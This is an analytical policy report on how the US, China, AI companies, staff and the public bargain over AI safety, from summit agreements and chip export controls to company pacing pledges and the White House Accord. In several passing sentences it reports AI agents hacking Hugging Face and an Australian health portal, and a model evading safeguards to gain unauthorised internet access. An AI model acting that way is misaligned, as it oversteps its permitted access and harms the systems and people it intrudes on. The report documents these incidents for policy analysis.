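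Officials held the first session in September, during trade talks in the United States. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Xi then visited Washington on September 24, two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and to hold the next exchange by November.

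Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. After the meeting, Bessent described an understanding about military AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day but gave no details. He had already told NBC that he and Xi did not get into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

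It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. The leaders discussed AI, but news reports from Shenzhen do not mention a separate meeting of experts or shared testing methods. At the same summit, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders approved a written declaration on nuclear risks.

### Two accounts of the same agreements

The two governments describe each agreement differently:

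| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors | A government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and an incident channel | An AI dialogue on risks and benefits, and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" | Cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

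The September accounts from the White House and Chinese state broadcaster CCTV give the same two results. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) also says that the next session would be in November. It still uses the term "artificial intelligence", although the White House said both leaders had agreed to replace it with "super intelligence".

The governments disagree more about where the talks should lead. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China could therefore present the talks as a step towards worldwide rules, and the United States could present them as a way to avoid such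 rules.

The Shenzhen accounts differ in substance. Xinhua's version of Xi's remarks, quoted by Rediff, is about keeping AI under human control in general and does not mention the military. The two versions are compatible, but a Chinese official could accept Xinhua's wording without accepting any particular restriction on weapons.

### What each side wants and holds

The United States wants to reduce shared dangers without giving up its lead. China wants fewer restrictions on technology and treatment as an equal. On November 13, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for more cooperation on AI and criticised the overuse of security to justify restrictions, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Chinese interest in the talks extends beyond chips. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that in February former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation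 on catastrophic AI risks.

Computing power is the main American asset. The best chip Chinese companies can buy with a licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

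Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for stricter controls, cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The gap between the countries' best models is much smaller. Anthropic estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead, but called such estimates uncertain.

Anthropic thinks Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones partly by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and using *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would benefit commercially from the restrictions it recommends.

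China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and this control over supply is its strongest leverage against the United States. In October 2025 it announced broad export restrictions, then suspended them after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The United States in turn suspended a rule that would have extended its own export restrictions to many Chinese subsidiaries. Participants in an unofficial dialogue described by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) identified rare earths, market access and the Entity List (an American list of organisations subject to export restrictions) as subjects for negotiation.

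China can also offer safety cooperation that the United States cannot easily replace. Most Chinese developers let anyone download their models, and users can then remove the safeguards. American companies can make their own models safer, but they cannot recall a Chinese model that terrorists have already downloaded.

Export controls can hold a rival back without negotiations, but the United States can use them to obtain concessions only if it is willing to relax them in return. Both uses become less effective as China develops its own chips. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while trying to build their own supply, although he thought they were probably many years behind. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump conceded China would make its own chips if the United States stopped selling them.

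### Chips for safety

One possible deal would have the United States relax its chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on safety. Both could benefit because each has something the other values. Suppose China gains 8 units of value from additional chips, and the United States loses 5 because its lead shrinks. In return, China adopts safety measures from which it loses 3 and the United States gains 10. Each side then has a net gain of 5.

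But if China takes the chips and drops the measures, it gains 8 and the United States loses 5. The United States should therefore agree only if it is more than 50% confident that China will comply.

Delivering the chips in stages would reduce this risk. With ten equal batches, the United States would lose only 0.5 if it discovered a breach before sending the next batch. China would save 0.3 by breaking its promise once, but would give up a net gain of 0.5 on every later batch. China would have a reason to comply until the final batch, so the arrangement should have no fixed end date.

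Renting computing power to China would be safer than selling it chips, because the owner can switch off a customer's access. But the November restrictions also made renting harder, so the United States had less to offer that it could later withdraw.

Singer opposes any trade of chips for safety and considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. He wants talks limited to extreme risks, beginning with how to test for them. This could work without a concession because China has started to take such risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the tests' results resembled his company's.

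Singer gives no detailed argument against the exchange itself, but a good one is that the United States would give up 5 for nothing if China would adopt the safety measures anyway. Even if the United States were sure that China would comply, the exchange would make sense only if the chance of China acting without it were below 50%. Offering the exchange could also lead China to delay measures it already planned to take.

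MacCarthy and Schonander also reject a trade and recommend "parallel" action, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would explain how it tests models and reduces risks, but neither would make its safety measures depend on the other's. They would leave export controls and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, also wants to keep export controls separate, but he hopes for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's.

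Parallel action can work for measures that each government wants regardless of what its rival does. It is less promising for a slowdown that requires sacrifices if each side does best by racing, whatever the other does. One side may then need compensation. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the side that is behind is more willing to join a pause if it expects a share of the gains.

Offering China chips therefore makes more sense in exchange for slowing AI development than for sharing test methods. But the chips would also help China develop AI faster if it later broke the deal. China would need to trust the United States as well, because American policy could change after China had accepted restrictions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, Bessent has taken a harder line, and Trump has acknowledged both views.

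### Negotiating from a larger lead

Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a 12-to-24-month lead over China in AI by 2028 through stricter export controls and action against distillation. It argues that this lead would discourage aggression and give the United States leverage over China on AI governance and trade. Anthropic supports discussing safety with Chinese experts but thinks such talks are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large.

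In Fearon's model, a party with a better fallback can demand a larger share, which supports part of this argument. A larger lead could also make development safer. Anthropic worries that companies in a close race would release models before testing them properly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with full enmity and known capabilities, raising the leader's margin from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the probability of disaster from 70% to 40%.

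In VOA's account of an expert panel, McGuire said a small lead also complicates talks because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A larger lead might persuade Chinese leaders to accept limits instead of waiting for their position to improve.

But the shift that improves American terms could also give China a reason to attack. Suppose China currently has a 40% chance of coming out ahead, and the American plan would reduce this to 10%. Under Nash's rule, that shift is worth 0.3 of the stake to the United States. In the two-period model, China would accept the shift if both periods mattered equally, but would do better by attacking now if the future mattered three times as much as today (0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.3 > 1). In that case, sabotage that worked half the time would also be worthwhile if China lost less than 0.45 of today's stake by attempting it.

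The reaction to Mythos fits both arguments. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst, quoted by Anthropic, compared China's position to sharpening swords while the other side had a Gatling gun. A month after the model's announcement, the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk. American strength may have made China more willing to negotiate, but both countries also learned from Mythos that criminals could soon have powerful hacking tools.

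Fear also makes mistakes more dangerous. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that deep mistrust could lead governments to misread AI-related cyber incidents as deliberate escalation. A country that expected to fall permanently behind would have less time to investigate.

What the United States says it will do with a lead therefore matters as much as the size of the lead. Anthropic says it does not want to undermine the interests of the Chinese people. But it also calls the prospect of the Communist Party leading in AI one of the greatest threats to a successful transition, and in the scenario it favours, Chinese AI companies are largely confined to a narrow group of autocracies. Chinese leaders could easily see that as a threat to their rule. A modest lead with credible promises of restraint would be safer than pursuing the largest possible lead.

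If its lead kept growing, the United States would also have a reason to keep waiting for better terms, as in Forethought's model, and might never make a deal.

### What other states can bargain with

Neither the United States nor China controls the entire chip supply chain. Anthropic credits companies in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands with creating the technology behind the most advanced chips. Chinese manufacturers have no access to ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, depend on foreign companies to service their older machines, and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Export controls on China therefore require help from other governments.

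Taiwan or the Netherlands could do great damage alone, since no other supplier could quickly replace TSMC or ASML. South Korea is in a weaker position because the American company Micron also makes fast memory. But threatening the United States would be risky for any of them, because they depend on American technology and, in Taiwan's case, on American support against a Chinese attack. They could more easily use their leverage to get better terms within an American-led coalition than to stop an American project.

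This leverage will shrink as both leaders build substitutes. Suppose a leader would lose 0.05 of the stake each year if a supplier cut it off, and a substitute would take four years to build. The leader would lose 0.20 in total, so the threat could raise the supplier's share by 0.10 under Nash's rule, ignoring the supplier's own losses. Two years later, both figures would be half as large. Making the threat could also speed up work on the substitute, as could AI that shortened chip research.

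Supplier states should therefore seek lasting benefits while others still need what they supply. A guaranteed supply of computing power or a vote in an inspection body would be worth more than a temporary reduction in tariffs. Even these rights could fail if a future leading AI state ignored its promises, but suppliers would still have a claim to defend after their factories became less important.

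Countries that host data centres can also influence the leaders. The Financial Times, cited by Anthropic, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. The November rules could weaken the host countries' position. Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he followed through, foreign governments would have fewer American chips on their territory to bargain with, and the United States could not use chips held abroad as a deposit to back a promise of restraint.

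Several proposals would bring more states into the negotiations. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a US-led coalition to shape AI rules, an idea raised at a G7 meeting, and a world AI cooperation organisation proposed by China. Because each proposal comes from one of the two leading states or its partners, smaller states might influence the details but be unable to restrain the sponsor. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

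A proposal from the Strategic Foresight Group depends less on either leader. It would use a common threshold of about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP to identify models that need special scrutiny, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). South Korea's AI law already uses 10²⁶ as a reference point, along with a model's capabilities and effects on society. The low end of the proposed range is 100 times the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, but crossing the threshold would trigger checks rather than a ban.

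Smaller states could gain leverage by setting common rules for access to their markets. A company might ignore a testing rule in one small country but comply if twenty countries adopted it. This would work only while companies needed foreign customers, and it would not affect secret or purely military projects.

### What the 2026 agreements require

The published terms do not require either country to slow down, limit training, disclose a model or accept an inspection. The most specific commitment is to hold another exchange by November, but the terms do not specify who will take part or what they will discuss.

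The incident channel could still help prevent a misunderstanding, but the September announcement did not say what would trigger an alert or what information a government would have to provide. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst interviewed by VOA, said each country would first need to require its major AI companies to report incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

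Slow reporting could defeat the purpose of the channel. CCTV News reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June, and that OpenAI discovered the breach in August but did not notify Australia until September 10. California and New York have passed laws on reporting serious incidents, with a deadline of about 72 hours in New York, but a state law does not ensure that the US government will pass a report to China.

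It is also uncertain whether the channel is working. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV he understood that it had started operating by early October. On November 10, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. For comparison, the Soviet Union and the United States signed their Cold War hotline agreement in June 1963 and had the hotline working by August.

The military understanding is even less precise. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Under the narrower version, a person could approve an operation and let AI choose thousands of targets.

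Human involvement may also provide little protection if people trust a mistaken system. CCTV News cites a CNN report that the US military prepared to board a merchant ship after AI-assisted analysis wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer discovered the mistake just before the operation. A rule that required only a human signature would have allowed the boarding.

These agreements mostly cover things both governments have their own reasons to do. They could reduce the risk of accidental war, but they do nothing to stop a country that sees an advantage in racing. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* estimates that it will take at least one or two years of work to produce a combination of technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit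 in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

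## Bargaining among AI companies and with governments

The agreements the United States and China reached in 2026 do not require any company to slow down. Within the United States, AI companies have begun making promises to one another about the pace of development, and the government has begun bargaining with them over safety checks and access to their models.

### What each side holds

Companies have the models, the staff who build them and most of the knowledge of what the systems can do. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that regulators may lack this knowledge and that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete. Companies also move faster than governments. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

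Governments can pass laws, cancel contracts, refuse permits for data centres and power plants, open investigations and, as a last resort, use force. But these powers belong to different parts of government. A US president can cancel a contract but needs Congress to pass a law, and a state legislature can regulate a company that the president wants to leave alone.

An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 shows the government and AI companies both using their bargaining power. After the release of Claude Mythos, the government wanted to examine powerful models before the public could use them. According to PPC Land, an earlier draft gave it 90 days, and Trump delayed signing after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, an investor who had advised him on AI. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the final order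 asks companies for a month, and participation is voluntary. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

### "I will if you will"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must have as its models become more dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

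The change is understandable, because a company that pauses alone in a close race mostly helps the companies that keep going. But a pause would also be most valuable in a close race, because that is when companies are most tempted to cut corners on safety.

Seven months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a way for competitors to slow down together. Outside evaluators would first work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would admit evaluators too.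 *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace.

Altman's pledge matched Anthropic's on evaluators, but neither company promised a particular speed. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to prevent an intelligence explosion, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

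The evaluators still matter because they could make a conditional promise believable. Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or go slowly, with these monthly payoffs to the first:

| | Second company goes slowly | Second company races |
|---|---|---|
| First company goes slowly | 6 | 1 |
| First company races | 8 | 4 |

If the second company promises to go slowly whatever happens, the first does best by racing. If the second promises to go slowly only while the first does too, racing brings the first company 8 a month until someone notices and 4 a month afterwards. Over a year, keeping the deal brings it 72. Cheating that takes *d* months to discover brings it 48 + 4*d*, so it gains from cheating only if the cheating stays hidden for more than six months.

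Faster detection also reduces the trust companies need to start cooperating. Suppose each company fears that the other will race from the start. If evaluators would detect this within one month, a company does better by going slowly as long as it sees more than a 13% chance that its rival is sincere. If detection takes four months, that chance must be more than 60%.

The deal becomes fragile when a short period of cheating produces a lasting lead. If the cheater could still earn 5.5 a month after discovery, it would benefit from cheating if it went undetected for only 2.4 months. AI that speeds up AI research could create such a lead, since a company that cheated would have a better model to do its research. The deal also weakens near its end. With four months left and no lasting lead, two months of undetected cheating are enough for the cheater to benefit.

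Each company also has to learn what the evaluators find at its competitors. If a report goes only to the board of the company being evaluated, the other companies cannot respond to it. The more companies the promise depends on, the more easily it fails. If a company promises to go slowly only while four others do, and each of the four is independently 90% likely to comply, the condition holds 66% of the time.

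Competition from China limits how far American companies could slow down under Amodei's plan, because he does not want China to overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The companies could use only part of their lead to make their systems safer. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

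### Companies that slow down alone

AI companies can pause some work without an agreement with anyone else. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused work on most of its capable models after one got around safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

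These pauses give a company time to repair its own systems, but they don't give competitors a reason to stop. Outsiders may still learn something from a pause, because the company knows more about its models than they do. Its willingness to fall behind competitors is better evidence that it sees a serious problem than another public warning would be.

Anthropic's next delay was not a response to an incident, Amodei said, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On November 30, the company said it would not begin pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of development, for its next model until at least January. It moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Smaller research projects continued, which would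 recover some of the lost time.

Anthropic also began an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. If it released such a model every 90 days, the wait would cover about 16% of the time between releases. Amodei wants a law to impose an initial wait of roughly 60 to 90 days, which would cover at least two-thirds of that time. Anthropic would lose much less from the longer wait if its competitors had to wait as long.

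On the same day, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies could raise the limit in steps after proving that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their results are hard to compare. Until laboratories use the same measure, no company can tell whether a competitor has stayed within the limit.

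Amodei (2026) thinks one company's example can change others without a formal deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This gives a company a commercial reason to be careful, but only where the precaution attracts enough talent or customers to cover its cost.

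Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to have this influence, which makes others race too. Amodei accepts that staying ahead speeds up the field, but believes Anthropic's overall effect has been good. The recruitment story does not show which of them is right, because the extra speed may matter more than the practices that spread.

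### What staff can demand

The recruitment effect works because skilled people can choose between employers. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures.

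Fortune (2026) describes the tools as a way to slow development if that ever became necessary. The letter did not demand an immediate slowdown. Its signatories also acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

The letter had support from senior management. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, all signed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In its official response, quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI said that the world might need to slow AI at some point and that the company hoped to help develop the means to do so. This support made the letter harder for Washington to dismiss, but it also meant that staff had not tested what they could force their employers to do.

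The strongest threat AI company staff can make is to resign together, but that threat will weaken as AI takes over their work. Suppose a mass resignation would delay a company's next model by six months today but by only one month in two years' time. To avoid a mass resignation today, the company should accept a safety measure that delays the model by three months, but in two years it could drop the measure. Staff are therefore in a similar position to a declining state, and they can't rely much on a promise to listen to them later.

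Employees would do better to seek rights that do not depend on how hard they are to replace. These could include a secure way to contact the board or outside evaluators, and legal protection for those who report danger. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, already protects some employees who do so. Such rights work only while people can see what the company is doing. If AI systems ran most experiments and a few executives controlled the records, there might be nobody else who knew enough to report a danger.

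A single resignation can still have an effect. Alberto credits researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September with helping to bring safety concerns into the mainstream. Automation could also make the remaining safety staff more important for a while, if a company cannot use its models without people to check them.

### Why competitors can't just agree

A joint slowdown could count as illegal collusion, and UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether one would be lawful. The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a professional society of engineers could not ban competitive bidding on the grounds that it would endanger the public.

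Even a public offer to slow down if others do could be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, acted against the coupon publisher Valassis for using a call with investors to invite its only major competitor to stop a price war. Agreements to share safety tests or give evaluators access are less likely to cause legal problems than an agreement to delay products, because they do not directly limit what companies sell.

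There is good reason to be suspicious of an agreement to slow down, because it could raise its members' profits as well as reduce a real danger. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor quoted by UA.News, argues that slowing down would help AI companies financially because each new generation of models costs much more to build. Nvidia has the opposite interest, since fewer training runs mean fewer orders for its chips.

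Government approval would solve much of the legal problem. Companies can already lobby together for a law that slows them all down. The Defense Production Act also gives them a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements under government supervision. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination will need government support. That need gives the Trump administration, which has so far opposed a slowdown, leverage over companies that want one.

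### The White House Accord

What the administration offered instead was a one-page agreement. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

- monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unauthorised access to other systems
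- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

The accord has no legal force. As Mondaq explains, it contains no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise compliance and does not define what auditors must test. It also sets no limit on the pace of development. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

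Trump gained a public response to the summer's incidents without having to regulate an industry whose success he considers part of his legacy. The companies gained his endorsement of "tremendous self-policing". Amodei also got outside evaluation and a statement that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law. The accord's wording was vague enough for both Amodei and Sacks to support it. Amodei called it "a start", while Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks treated it as more of a finished solution.

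The accord became more specific on December 3. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees will only "aim" to review compliance by January 31. A missed deadline would be easy to see, but a company could meet the auditor deadline by hiring a friendly auditor.

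Voluntary promises can also have legal consequences. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) argues that the FTC could punish companies that break public commitments. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the agency is already investigating several AI companies, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the White House task force on AI. A company might therefore keep a promise to the White House for fear of FTC action. But vague promises are hard to enforce, and an administration could ignore violations by companies it favoured.

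### Rules with penalties

Binding rules give governments more bargaining power. Outside audits are a matter of law in Illinois, so a company there cannot treat them simply as a favour to the White House. The European Union's AI Act goes further for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It lets the European Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce serious risks or withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

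The Commission's power to remove a model from the European market may matter more than the fine. A company with €50 billion in revenue could be fined at most €1.5 billion. If following a rule meant a delay that cost €2 billion, the company would do better to pay the fine, even if it was certain to be caught. Losing all its European sales would be harder to accept. However, this leverage depends on the European market, so it gives the Commission little control over a model that a company uses only for research in California.

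In the United States, companies and states are also bargaining over *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws. A company may accept stricter federal duties if they replace many different state rules. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says that federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. But UA.News reports that a draft bill promoted by Anthropic leaked in October, and that one of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on preemption.

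Ferguson has warned that companies could use fears about safety to obtain rules that protect them from competition. The economist Alex Tabarrok, also quoted by UA.News, doubts that this describes the current debate. He argues that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, and that business loses power as an issue becomes politically important. The details of a law could still favour large companies. Amodei wants his rules to apply only to developers at or near the frontier, but would let regulators set the threshold.

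### The Department of War and Anthropic

A dispute over military use of AI in early 2026 shows how far a government can go when a company refuses its terms. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

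Officials threatened to end Anthropic's contract, worth up to $200 million, and to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could make military contractors stop using its products. They also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force it to cooperate. Amodei replied that these threats contradicted each other, since officials were calling the company a danger and its model essential. Still, the government needed only one of the threats to work, and each would have harmed the company.

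The government's position was strong because it had other suppliers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that OpenAI and Google were negotiating over the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. In the letter, employees of both companies accused the government of trying to divide the companies and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

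Suppose three companies could supply the models and each is 70% likely to refuse. The government fails only if all three refuse, which happens 34% of the time. If each company becomes 90% likely to refuse after learning that the others probably will, the government fails 73% of the time. The letter could therefore have strengthened Anthropic's position without any employee resigning.

The companies did not stay united. At the end of February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department announced it would label the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement, which it said included principles on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California suspended the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it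 considered the case.

Because the courts could restrain the government, Anthropic had a better fallback than it would have had without them. But the department still found another supplier after Anthropic refused, and the punishment showed other companies what could happen if they refused too. The two sides also kept dealing with each other. Anthropic praised Trump's executive order in June, and in September Amodei signed the accord beside him.

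### Government control of frontier projects

A government that regarded superintelligence as decisive might want to direct its development as well as buy the results. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The government could run such a programme by contracting with private companies, buying shares in them, or taking over their laboratories.

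Merging projects would remove some of the pressure to race, which is why Armstrong and colleagues suggest it. But a single American project would still have to compete with China, and putting the government in charge could make that competition more hostile.

Companies can resist a government takeover partly because the government needs their staff, and seizing a data centre would not make the researchers do good work. Automation would weaken this protection, just as it weakens the staff's position against their employers. Once a model could do most of the research, a government that controlled the model and the chips would need far fewer willing people. A company that expected this might hide its progress, or try to make officials so dependent on its systems that they would not risk seizing the company.

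Amodei's proposed law would leave companies in private hands but let a regulator block dangerous models. This seems safer than a takeover by the president, because no single office would both build the systems and decide whether they were safe to use. If a takeover did happen, Congress and the courts would need their own access to the project, with evaluators whom the president could not dismiss. They would need to secure that access before the government had a system powerful enough to let it ignore them.

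## What the public can bargain with

Governments and companies share power partly because they need people. Workers can strike, taxpayers can resist, soldiers can refuse orders, and a population with nothing left to lose can revolt. Voting also gives people leverage, but rulers often granted the vote because they feared what people would do without it.

### Why rulers gave up power

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) use a commitment problem to explain why rich elites in the 19th century gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. An elite could calm an angry population with money, but revolts are possible only at certain times, and once the danger passed the elite would have no reason to keep paying. The vote let people set taxes even when they posed no threat.

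Suppose a poor household earns 1 unit a year, the highest workable tax would give it 1 more, and a revolution would give it 1.5 a year permanently. It values each year at 90% of the year before. If the elite pays only when a revolt is possible, and that happens in 20% of years, the elite's promise to pay is worth a discounted average of 1.28 a year, so the household revolts. With the vote, it gets 2 every year and has no reason to revolt. If a revolt were possible in more than 44% of years, payments would be enough to prevent one without extending the vote.

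A constant threat can therefore win people money without winning them power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) notes that Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the party he was trying to outbid. It also cites Aidt and Jensen's finding that extensions of the vote across Europe between 1820 and 1938 tended to follow signs of a revolutionary threat.

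Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and its taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also helped extend the vote, especially to women. To the extent that values mattered, people might keep some of their rights even after losing their economic leverage.

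Advanced AI could make the commitment problem worse. If people expect to permanently lose the ability to revolt, a promise of payments is worth only 1.1 a year in the example, so they should demand a lasting share of power instead. But the model assumes that nobody can take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that it is hard to exclude people once they have the vote and have formed parties, partly because they can respond with strikes, disobedience and unrest. If AI made those responses harmless, the vote would be less secure too.

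### Revenue without workers

Countries rich in oil or minerals often have worse governments, because their rulers can raise money without a productive population. Economists call this the resource curse. *The Intelligence Curse*, published in 2025, argues that AI could have the same effect everywhere.

Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's education, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $400,000. At a 30% tax rate, the government gets back $120,000. If AI cuts that increase to $100,000, the government gets back only $30,000. Parents may still want human teachers for their children, but the government no longer has a financial reason to pay for them.

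Total tax revenue could still rise, because AI companies would pay more. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where the money comes from. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD countries in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A government that spends its AI revenue on a basic income could also fall behind a competing government that spends it on data centres.

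### A slow loss of influence

People could also lose influence even as their incomes rose. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today mainly because they need people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Judges and officials also use discretion when they apply the law.

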